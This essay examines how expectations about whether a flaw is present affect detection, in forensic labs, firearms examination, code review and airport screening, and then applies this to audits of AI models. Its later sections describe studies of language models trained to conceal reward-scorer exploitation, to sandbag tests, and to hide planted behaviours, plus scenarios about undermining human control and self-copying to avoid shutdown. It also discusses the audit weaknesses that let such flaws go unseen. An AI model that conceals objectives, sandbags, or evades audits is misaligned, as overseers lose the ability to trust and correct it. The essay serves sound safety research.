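| | Knows it is a test | Knows a target is present | Knows the kind of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine sample disguised as a patient's | no | no | yes, a list of drugs |
| Urine sample sent as a test, possibly drug-free | yes | no | yes, a list of drugs |
| Code review in an experiment, no special instructions | yes | no | no |
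| The same, with a request to look for security problems | yes | no | yes, roughly |
| The same, with a warning that there is a security flaw | yes | yes | yes, roughly |

A searcher should put a target's prevalence at 100% only if she knows that one is present, and she may not know that even when the test is announced. For example, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, sent 50 commercial laboratories samples both openly and in disguise, and some of the samples contained no drugs.

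### Samples in disguise

In a comparison published by the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in 1977, laboratories did better when they knew they were being tested. Most performed acceptably on samples that arrived by mail as tests, but many performed poorly on identical samples disguised as specimens from patients. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that both false negatives and false positives were more frequent with the disguised samples.

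Hansen, Caudill and Boone also concluded, in a 1985 study for the CDC, that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew were tests. They evaluated 13 laboratories that screened urine for methadone clinics, and had the clinics submit prepared samples as if they came from patients. They also found that the laboratories often could not detect drugs at the concentrations their contracts required, a problem that greater care might not solve.

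Effort explains the 1977 result better than expected prevalence does. Technicians missed more drugs and raised more false alarms on the disguised samples, as one would expect from less careful work. If they had only expected fewer drugs, they should have missed more but raised fewer false alarms. Some of the extra errors may also have happened outside the analysis, since disguised samples go through the normal system of labels, forms and storage, and can be mixed up on the way.

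*A novel proficiency test* mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories that stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments when a test sample arrives. A laboratory may also analyse the test sample several times and report the average, although it analyses a normal sample only once.

Averaging measurements can greatly reduce misses. Suppose a sample contains 10% more of a drug than the cut-off for a positive result, and a single measurement is typically off by 10% of the cut-off. A laboratory that takes one measurement will miss the drug about 16% of the time. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error and reduces the miss rate to about 2%. If the laboratory averages four measurements during a test but takes only one in ordinary work, its miss rate in the test will be about a seventh of its ordinary rate, whatever the analysts believe about prevalence.

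### Houston's unannounced tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which does most of its work for the city's police, has run unannounced tests since 2015. Its quality staff invent a suspect, an offence and an address, package the evidence as the police would, and submit it through the police property room. They aim for about 5% of each section's monthly casework. The programme was still running in 2025, according to the Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026).

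By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases. All the results were satisfactory, and analysts recognised 51 of the cases, about 6%, as tests.

| Section | Completed | Recognised as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 |
| Firearms, excluding verifications | 25 | 3 |
| Other sections | 30 | 0 |

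The table leaves out 40 firearms verifications, because the examiners knew about those.

Small details made analysts suspect that some cases were tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began to write more messily or with the wrong hand. Two analysts who worked near each other found that their drug samples had almost identical chemical profiles. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own reference collection. Another correctly suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar", though she had never examined it before.

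The count of 51 leaves out analysts who suspected a test but kept quiet, but the laboratory encouraged them to speak up by giving a gift card to anyone who correctly identified a test. A wrong guess cost a dollar. The reward also gave analysts a reason to look for signs of a test in every case, and Hundl and colleagues say that it made them hyperaware of the programme.

Knowing that any case could be a test may improve the work, because an analyst who wants to do well on tests has to be careful with every case. The results then show how a laboratory performs while it runs such a testing programme, much as a screener's record under Threat Image Projection shows how she performs while the software is inserting weapons.

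Houston's perfect record does not contradict the CDC's findings. Measuring the effect of announcing a test requires both announced and unannounced results on similar samples, and Houston's record covers only unannounced tests. Many of the cases were also poor tests of whether analysts miss things. A fingerprint case counted as satisfactory even if no print appeared, as long as the analyst had used the right sequence of techniques.

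In firearms testing, a "satisfactory" rating can include many inconclusive answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 unannounced test cases from December 2015 to June 2021, in which examiners compared fired bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. The examiners never declared a match between items from different guns, and never ruled out a true match. But they called 31% of the true matches and 74% of the true non-matches inconclusive, and the laboratory accepted these answers as satisfactory.

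Together, these make up 225 of 529 comparisons, or 43%. The published figure is 40.3% because its total includes 29 items that were unfit for comparison. Some of the items were deliberately difficult, so many of these answers may have been the best anyone could give. Still, if we treat matches as the targets, the examiners detected 69% of them, which is hard to guess from a report of no unsatisfactory results.

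### Expecting a match

People who know they are being tested may think that nobody would send a test with nothing to find. If so, announcing the test will raise perceived prevalence, even though nobody has told them that a target is present.

This seems to have happened in an American firearms test in 2023. A commercial provider sent examiners a reference bullet from a known gun and four other bullets, and asked which of the four came from that gun. None of them did. Almost everyone ruled out one bullet, which came from an obviously different type of gun. For the other three, 19.2% of the answers were false matches, according to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026). The error rate on the provider's firearms tests is usually 1% or less.

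A committee of the examiners' professional association interviewed several people who had made these mistakes, and some had been "assuming an identification had to be present". Scurich and Albright argue that this expectation led some examiners to guess and probably led others to see enough similarity where there was none. In an earlier test with many false matches, an examiner with over 30 years' experience had also assumed that every sample matched one of the known guns.

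These examiners raised false alarms much as searchers do when targets are very common. An announced test can therefore make people look worse as well as better. If the 2023 test had contained a true match, their readiness to declare one would have raised their scores.

Expected prevalence is only one possible explanation for the false matches. One examiner wrongly believed that his laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers, so he gave the definite answer that seemed nearest. Others treated a lack of obvious differences as proof of a match. The bullets also varied between test kits, so some examiners had a harder test than others. And there were fewer independent mistakes than the 19.2% suggests. The three bullets came from the same gun, and the 22% of examiners who made any false match averaged 2.6 each. Most of the errors therefore came from about 60 people who seem to have made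 one wrong judgement and applied it repeatedly.

In Houston's unannounced cases, examiners made 72 comparisons between bullets from different guns and declared no false matches. This doesn't show that they were more cautious because they did not know about the test, since the bullets differed from those in other tests, a second examiner always checked the conclusion, and the laboratory's training or policies may have made its staff more cautious. Scurich and Albright think that examiners may expect a match even more strongly in real cases, where police often send in a suspect's gun and ask them to match the bullets to it. To separate these influences, researchers would have to give examiners the same bullets but different information about how likely a match is.

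### Developers who know what to look for

Software developers routinely read one another's changes to a program before adopting them, a practice called code review. They usually check whether the code works, and may not consider whether an attacker could abuse it. Two experiments tested whether developers find more security flaws when someone draws their attention to security.

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change to a system for managing employees' holidays. They had planted one of two security flaws in the change. One let an attacker insert database commands through an input field, a well-known weakness called SQL injection. The other let a user exploit the program by entering a negative number where only a positive one made sense.

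The researchers did not mention security before the first review. Afterwards they said the study was about security, defined a vulnerability, and asked about the participants' knowledge and habits. Then they warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
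| Found after the warning, by those who had missed it | 13 of 28 (46%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |
| Found by the end | 65 of 80 (81%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |

Every developer got the warning together with a second chance to look. Some might have found the flaw on a second reading without any warning, so the experiment can't show how much the warning itself contributed. The rise from 65% to 81% combines the effects of looking again, knowing that there was a flaw and knowing that it concerned security.

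The participants' own explanations suggest that it helped to look for the right kind of flaw. The most common reason they gave for finding the SQL injection only on the second attempt was that they had needed a reminder to think about security. This is plausible because many had been reading the code for ordinary mistakes, though people are not always good judges of why they missed something.

Even after being warned that there was a flaw, two-thirds of the developers with the unchecked number never found it. Some said they lacked the knowledge or experience. Eight had noticed an ordinary bug, which the researchers had planted to check whether people were taking the task seriously, and mistook it for the vulnerability. People who know there is one flaw to find have good reason to keep searching, but they may stop when they find the wrong one.

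*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) came closer to isolating the effect of attention. The researchers asked 150 participants to review code with two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe encryption method. One group got no special instructions. Another was told that the researchers were interested in security issues, but not that the code contained any. Two more groups were told the same thing and given a security checklist, which was general for one group and tailored to the code and its flaws for the other.

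Braz and colleagues report that asking people to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find the vulnerabilities. The increase may be smaller than that, because the 2021 paper used "seven times more likely" to describe an odds ratio of 6.9, when the detection rates were 65% and 21%, a ratio of about three. If the eight is also an odds ratio, it could mean, for example, a rise from 20% to 67%, which would still be a very large effect for one instruction.

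The checklists brought no significant further improvement, even when they pointed towards the flaws in the code. Apparently most of the benefit came from thinking about security at all. Attention to the right kind of flaw best explains the gain, though expected prevalence may have contributed. A developer who hears that researchers are interested in security issues could easily guess that they had planted some in the code.

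A study of people writing code rather than reviewing it strengthens the case for attention as the explanation. Naiakshina and colleagues asked 40 computer science students to write a program, and told half of them to make it secure. Twelve of these 20 protected the users' passwords to some degree, while none of the other 20 did so securely. The task involved no planted flaw, so a belief that one was present cannot explain the difference.

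Every code change in the two review experiments contained a vulnerability, so the experiments can't show how often prompted developers would report one in sound code. An experiment that included sound code could also tell some people only that a flaw was likely and others only that security mattered, to measure how much of the benefit of prompting depends on expected prevalence. Telling searchers different prevalences can change their criterion, but the searchers in the experiments that found this already knew exactly what they were looking for.

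### Undercover at the checkpoint

In undercover tests at airports, screeners have all three kinds of knowledge only to the extent that they do in ordinary work. They don't know that a passenger is a tester or that he is carrying a prohibited item, and they are looking for everything on the usual long list. In June 2015, ABC News reported that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2017, it reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later round of tests.

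These numbers don't measure the low-prevalence effect. A checkpoint can fail because the tester has hidden the item well, the equipment can't detect it, staff don't follow the procedure, or a screener misses something visible on her screen. In one of the 2015 tests, a tester set off an alarm, and the officer who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The alarm had given the officer good reason to expect something, so low expectations probably don't explain the miss.

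A checkpoint's overall failure rate is a poor measure of the screener's performance. Suppose that the equipment makes a hidden item visible in 40% of attempts, the screener reports 70% of the visible items, and the search that follows finds 80% of those she reports. The checkpoint would stop 22% of the testers, a failure rate of 78%. If the screener never missed a visible item, the failure rate would still be 68%.

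The checkpoint tests were unannounced, so screeners can't have done better by trying harder for a test. They may well have done worse because they expected hidden items to be rare, but to measure that effect, the testers would have to repeat the same concealments at a checkpoint where such items were common. Threat Image Projection comes closer to measuring the screener's own share of the failures, because it puts the weapon directly into the image she sees.

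## What planted-flaw tests say about real audits of AI models

An undercover tester at an airport knows what is in his bag, so he can tell whether the checkpoint has failed. Someone who audits an AI model before its release looks for objectives or habits that the developer did not intend, such as misleading users. If she finds none, she has no similar way to tell whether the model is sound or she has missed something.

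Researchers have therefore begun testing auditors on models with planted flaws. How far the results apply to real audits depends largely on what the auditors knew and whether any of the models were flawless.

### One hidden objective, four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, March 2025) describes an auditing game with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers often train such models with an automatic scorer that rates their answers, and these scorers make systematic mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit those mistakes and then to conceal that it did so.

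Four teams looked for concerning behaviour in the model and tried to explain it. They did not know what the objective was or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe the teams' task as working out the hidden objective that the other side had trained into the model, so the teams had good reason to assume there was one. The game also included no model without a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often the teams would wrongly report one.

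Three successes in four attempts give a detection rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 99%. This interval understates the uncertainty about detecting other flaws, because all four teams examined the same model. Adding more teams would have shown more precisely how easy this particular flaw was to find, but little about other flaws. It is also doubtful whether the four results should be combined, because the teams had different levels of access. All three teams with full access succeeded, which gives an interval from 29% to 100%.

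### Fifty-six flawed models

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the test repeatable by giving the auditor's job to an AI agent, a program that chooses its own questions for the model. The researchers built 56 models for it to audit, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either sample conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

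The agent's instructions state that the researchers have planted a behaviour. Regular reminders repeat this and tell the agent to keep searching even if it is certain it has found the behaviour. At the end, the agent may submit ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right.

When the agent could only converse with the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model not to confess it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with invented documents and the weaker training against confessing, but in only 22.2% on models trained with sample conversations and the stronger training against confessing.

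All 56 models have a planted flaw, so these results can't include a false alarm rate. The scoring doesn't penalise false alarms either, since nine of the ten guesses in a successful run can be wrong. With the same instructions, the agent would probably report several flaws in a flawless model too.

### When some of the models are innocent

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, did include flawless models. Their game was about sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it could. If a model sandbags in a test of dangerous abilities, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

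A "red team" prepared five models for the main game. Two sandbagged unless their input contained a kind of password, which let the red team prove that these models could do better. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. A "blue team" of three or four people, who knew that a model might not be sandbagging, then had to say how likely each one was to be doing so.

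In a practice game with five simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the three innocent models. In the main game, after 160 person-hours, the team had accused all three innocent models and one of the two sandbaggers, and declared the other sandbagger the only model fit for release. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had cleared, but dropped its accusation against the other.

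| Test | Flawless models | Did auditors have reason to think every model was flawed? | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | none | yes | by 3 of 4 teams | not measurable |
| *AuditBench* | none | yes, the instructions say so | in 35.5% of runs, or 58.0% with the best tool | not measurable |
| Sandbagging, practice game | 3 of 5 | no | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, main game, first phase | 3 of 5 | no | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
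| Sandbagging, main game, second phase | 3 of 5 | no | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates, but the comparison is still useful. The blue team caught one of two sandbaggers in the practice game and in both phases of the main game, so a test without innocent models would have given all three the same score. The team's judgement was far worse in the main game, but only the results for the innocent models show this.

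Expectations caused at least one of the false alarms. An innocent model called Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team knew and trusted, but the red team had padded it to look bigger. The blue team expected more of a bigger model and found Yew's clumsy mistakes suspicious. The rules may also have contributed. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every innocent model. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its estimates for this reason.

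### Reasons to stop looking

An auditor who is sure that a model has a flaw has no reason to stop looking until she finds it or runs out of time, but if she isn't sure, she will gradually come to doubt that there is anything to find.

Suppose a week's work has a 30% chance of exposing a flaw if there is one. An auditor who knows there is a flaw has a 30% chance of success each week. One who thinks there is a 10% chance of a flaw can expect only a 3% chance of success in the first week. If she finds nothing in four weeks, she should lower her estimate of the probability of a flaw to 2.6%, which gives the fifth week a 0.8% chance of success. If other models are waiting to be audited, it makes sense for her to stop.

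This is the quitting threshold on a scale of weeks instead of seconds. It seems likely to carry over to audits because it depends only on people wanting to use their time well. A fixed time budget would weaken it, since an auditor hired for 160 hours will probably work all of them. But she still has to decide how long to pursue each suspicion, and she may give up sooner if she expects to find nothing. *AuditBench* does not test this, because the researchers kept the agent going until it had produced a set amount of text.

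Auditors can also miss a flaw because they run out of time to test for it. Oak, one of the sandbaggers, underperformed only on certain hacking exercises. In the second phase, the blue team's best method was to train a model on a single correct solution and check whether its scores rose sharply, but they did not have time to try this on the hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. They think this would have persuaded the team that Oak was sandbagging.

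### Reasons to dismiss what one finds

Rarity could make auditors require more evidence before reporting a flaw, too. Language models do many odd things, such as repeating a command that has already failed. An auditor who knows that there is a flaw will treat every oddity as a possible clue. If she has audited twenty models and found nothing seriously wrong, she may more easily attribute an oddity to the model's ordinary incompetence. Reporting a flaw may also delay a release, which puts her in a similar position to a factory inspector whose false alarms stop the production line.

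However, auditors can hardly learn this strictness as people do in the laboratory, where expectations form over some 20 to 50 searches. Few people have done 50 audits of AI models, and an auditor seldom finds out whether a model she passed had a flaw. Without feedback, the low-prevalence effect is much weaker, and in a task with coloured dots it reversed. If auditors are strict, it is more likely because they expect flaws to be rare from the start, as the professionals who classified blood cells seem to have done.

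A long audit also contains many short searches. An auditor may read thousands of a model's answers, most of which show no sign of the flaw. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Prasanna, Tay and Westover, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measured how often some of the *AuditBench* models showed their planted behaviour in reply to ordinary requests. The rates ranged from about 0.01% for one behaviour to over 80% for another. At 0.01%, someone who read 1,000 such answers would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one example.

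An audit has two prevalences: the share of models that have a flaw, and the share of a flawed model's answers that reveal it. An auditing game can raise the first to 100% while keeping the second as low as in a real audit. If auditors overlook a strange answer because they have just read 500 normal ones, they should also do so in the game, and its detection rate will already include those misses. But the game removes their doubt about whether there is a flaw to find.

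### Auditors that follow instructions

AI agents now do some of this work, and they don't get bored or daydream. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer used an AI auditor to test models in 16 scenarios. Each scenario gave a model a task and a chance to weaken a human control over the model, which the task didn't require. The auditor ran the scenarios repeatedly to measure how often each model took that chance.

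They don't show what share of flaws an audit of this kind would find, and the report includes an example of how it could miss one. In a scenario that tested whether models would copy themselves elsewhere to avoid a shutdown, several models got a perfect score. Their transcripts showed that they had overlooked that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so the scenario hadn't tested whether they would copy themselves to prevent that.

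AI auditors don't learn from a long run of audits that find nothing, but their instructions can tell them what to expect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models to judge whether a human or an AI had written each of a set of German texts, and told them that AI had written 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons and left discriminability roughly unchanged, as signal detection theory predicts.

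After that change, an ideal judge would put the odds that an AI wrote any given text 16 times higher. Laubrock tested six models before and after the additional training that turns a language model into an assistant. Before this training, the models adjusted their odds too little, and after it, most adjusted them too much.

If AI auditors overreact in the same way, telling them how rare flaws really are could make them far too reluctant to report one. A drop in prevalence from 50% to 1% should divide the odds of a flaw by 99. An auditor that shifted the log odds 50% too far would behave as if the prevalence were 0.1%. But Laubrock's models were small by current standards and gave one-word answers, often the same answer to nearly every text. An agent that can investigate for hours may react quite differently.

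Instructions can shift an AI judge's criterion without mentioning prevalence. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that the judges' leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Across all the designs tested, the judges' accuracy averaged 96.5%.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), most AI judges kept the large majority of their verdicts when given more context. That experiment did not vary a stated prevalence, so it doesn't contradict Laubrock's, but it is a reason not to assume that every sentence in a prompt has an effect.

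The transcripts an AI auditor has just read could also affect its judgments, perhaps in the opposite direction. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that language models rated documents as less relevant after judging highly relevant ones. By a similar contrast, a slightly odd transcript might look more suspicious to an AI auditor after a long run of harmless ones.

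The instructions in *AuditBench* therefore probably affect its success rates, but these studies can't tell us by how much.

### Why real flaws might be easier to find

Everything so far suggests that planted-flaw tests overstate an auditor's ability, but a planted flaw can also be harder to find than a natural one, because someone has tried to hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a genuinely weaker model, and the blue team could find nothing suspicious in one sandbagger's answers. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that learned to sandbag by accident might have to reason about when and how to underperform, and could reveal the sandbagging in its written reasoning.

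Planted flaws can also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training, the kind used to plant flaws, leaves readable traces inside a model. Flaws that emerge throughout training may be more diffuse. Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing test model reliably uses strategy to evade audits, as a more capable model might. We therefore can't assume that planted flaws are generally harder or easier to find than real ones, and the difference in difficulty could easily outweigh any effect of rarity.

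A more hopeful argument is that an auditor who notices something odd can design a test for it. A participant in a laboratory search has to answer from what she has seen, so her criterion decides the outcome. Suppose the auditor's first look raises suspicion about 95% of flawed models and 40% of flawless ones. If follow-up tests confirm 95% of the justified suspicions and 10% of the unjustified ones, she will find about 90% of the flawed models and accuse 4% of the flawless ones. She can be lenient at first because the later tests will correct most of her false alarms.

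This works only if a good follow-up test exists. For sandbagging, the blue team tried many prompts to see whether a model's results would improve, but innocent models improved too, and the team never found a principled way to tell them from sandbaggers. Training on a correct solution was more informative. It raised the team's estimate of the probability of sandbagging from 25% to 96% for one sandbagger and lowered it from 91% to 49% for an innocent model. But it also raised another innocent model's score on a science test by ten percentage points, and the team continued to accuse that model.

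Follow-up tests also can't help with something the auditor overlooked or immediately dismissed. They should protect audits much better against an overly strict criterion than against ending the search too soon.

### What a clean audit is worth

The chance that a model has a flaw after an audit finds none depends on the prior probability p of a flaw, the audit's detection rate D and its false alarm rate F.

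P(flaw | nothing found) = p(1 − D) / [p(1 − D) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

The top line is the probability that there is a flaw and the auditor misses it. The bottom line adds the probability that there is no flaw and the auditor correctly reports none. Nobody knows the true value of p for AI models, so the 10% in this table is only an illustration.

| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit, no false alarms | With 20% false alarms | With 50% false alarms |
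|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 8.9% | 13.5% |

Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being flawed before an audit, and that auditors find 90% of planted flaws but only 60% of flaws in real audits. If there are no false alarms and the audit finds nothing, a developer who relied on the planted-flaw test would put the remaining risk at 1.1%, when it is really 4.3%. If auditors found 30% of flaws in real audits, finding nothing would lower the risk only to 7.2%.

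With the interval from the game by Marks and colleagues, the remaining risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 8.3%, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the result applies to real audits. If p were 50% instead of 10%, a clean audit with a 60% detection rate and no false alarms would leave a 29% risk.

The bottom right-hand figure is higher than the 10% the auditor started with because she accuses half of the flawless models but only 30% of the flawed ones. A model that passes is therefore more likely than average to have a flaw. Something similar happened in the first phase of the main sandbagging game, where the only model the team cleared was a sandbagger.

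False alarms also distort estimates of how common flaws are. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) gives the share of models in which an auditor reports a flaw as D × p + F × (1 − p), where p is the share of models that are flawed, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. If 10% of models are flawed, and auditors report flaws in 60% of the flawed models and 20% of the flawless ones, they will report flaws in 24% of all models, and three-quarters of those reports will be wrong.

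### Four auditors with the same score

A test in which every model is flawed measures only the detection rate, D. This is a problem even for someone who cares only about missed flaws, because a high D can come from high discriminability or from a lax criterion.

The table, which assumes bell curves of equal width, shows four imaginary auditors who each find 84% of the flaws in such a test. The last two columns show how they would do in real audits where 10% of models have a flaw and their employer accepts false alarms on only 2.3% of flawless models.

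| d′ | Criterion in the test | False alarm rate the test would have shown with flawless models | Flaws found in real audits | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 84% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0 | 16% | 50% | 5.4% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 50% | 16% | 8.7% |
| 0 | −1 | 84% | 2.3% | 10% |

The two auditors have identical test scores, but one has a d′ of 3 and the other has a d′ of 0. The first works just as well as before. The second had been accusing models at random, so her clean audits are no evidence that a model is free of flaws.

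The bottom row is an extreme case, because most auditing games require more than a yes or no. In *AuditBench* the agent has to name the behaviour, and an agent that reports a flaw in every model will usually name the wrong one. With ten guesses, though, it could occasionally be right just by listing common worries about AI.

The study by Prasanna and colleagues suggests that this is a real possibility for some behaviours. They trained a model to imitate one without a planted flaw, then pressed it to reveal its hidden goals. For 12 of the 14 *AuditBench* behaviours, the model falsely confessed in at most 1.5% of its answers. For self-promotion and for trying to make users emotionally attached, the figure was 16.5%, because the model tended to invent goals such as keeping users engaged. An auditor who believed these answers would have reported two flaws that nobody had planted.

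These percentages describe single answers, so they don't measure how often an auditor would accuse a flawless model after a full investigation. In another part of the study, an AI auditor read a few of a model's answers and was allowed to conclude that there was no hidden behaviour. Testing auditors with that option on a mix of flawed and flawless models would measure the false alarm rate.

### An experiment to measure the gap

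Researchers could measure how much auditors benefit from knowing that there is a flaw by giving the same models to auditors with different expectations. This would be fairly easy with AI agents, because an agent with no memory of earlier audits can't notice how common flaws have been. The researchers could use equal numbers of flawed and flawless models and change only the information about prevalence in the instructions.

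For example, they could adapt *AuditBench* as follows.

1. Add flawless models that have had a similar amount of harmless training, so that the agent can't succeed just by detecting that somebody has altered the model. Taylor and colleagues gave their innocent models odd habits partly for this reason.
2. Tell the agent in a third of the runs that the model has a planted flaw, in another third that it may have one, and in the rest that about one model in 20 does.
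3. Let the agent stop when it likes, and record how long it searched and what it tried.
4. Let it answer that there is no flaw, or name one flaw and say how confident it is.

If telling the agent that flaws are rare changed only its criterion, detections and false alarms would both fall, and discriminability (d′) would stay the same. If it made the agent give up sooner, searches would be shorter and d′ would probably fall too. The confidence ratings would help check whether the two bell curves are equally wide; if they aren't, a steady d′ could be misleading. If detection hardly changed, the success rate in a planted-flaw test could be a reasonable guide to real audits by the same agent, at least for similar flaws.

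It is hard to be sure that a model without a planted flaw has no other flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the model they started from may already have had quirks, and an agent's report of one would look like a false alarm. Human experts would have to examine a sample of these apparent false alarms without knowing which models had a planted flaw.

Running enough audits is feasible with AI agents but much harder with human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents to audit each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in the detection rate from 90% to 60%, researchers would need about 32 audits of flawed models under each of the two conditions. At 160 hours each, these 64 audits would take human auditors more than 10,000 hours, not counting any audits of flawless models.

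For one condition to have a true prevalence of 5%, researchers would have to mix the 32 flawed models with about 600 flawless ones, and that condition alone would take about 50 years of one person's work. They could avoid most of that work by giving human auditors shorter tasks, such as judging a set of transcripts in an hour. Shorter tasks would show whether believing that flaws are rare makes auditors dismiss suspicious answers, but would provide little evidence about whether they abandon a long investigation too early.
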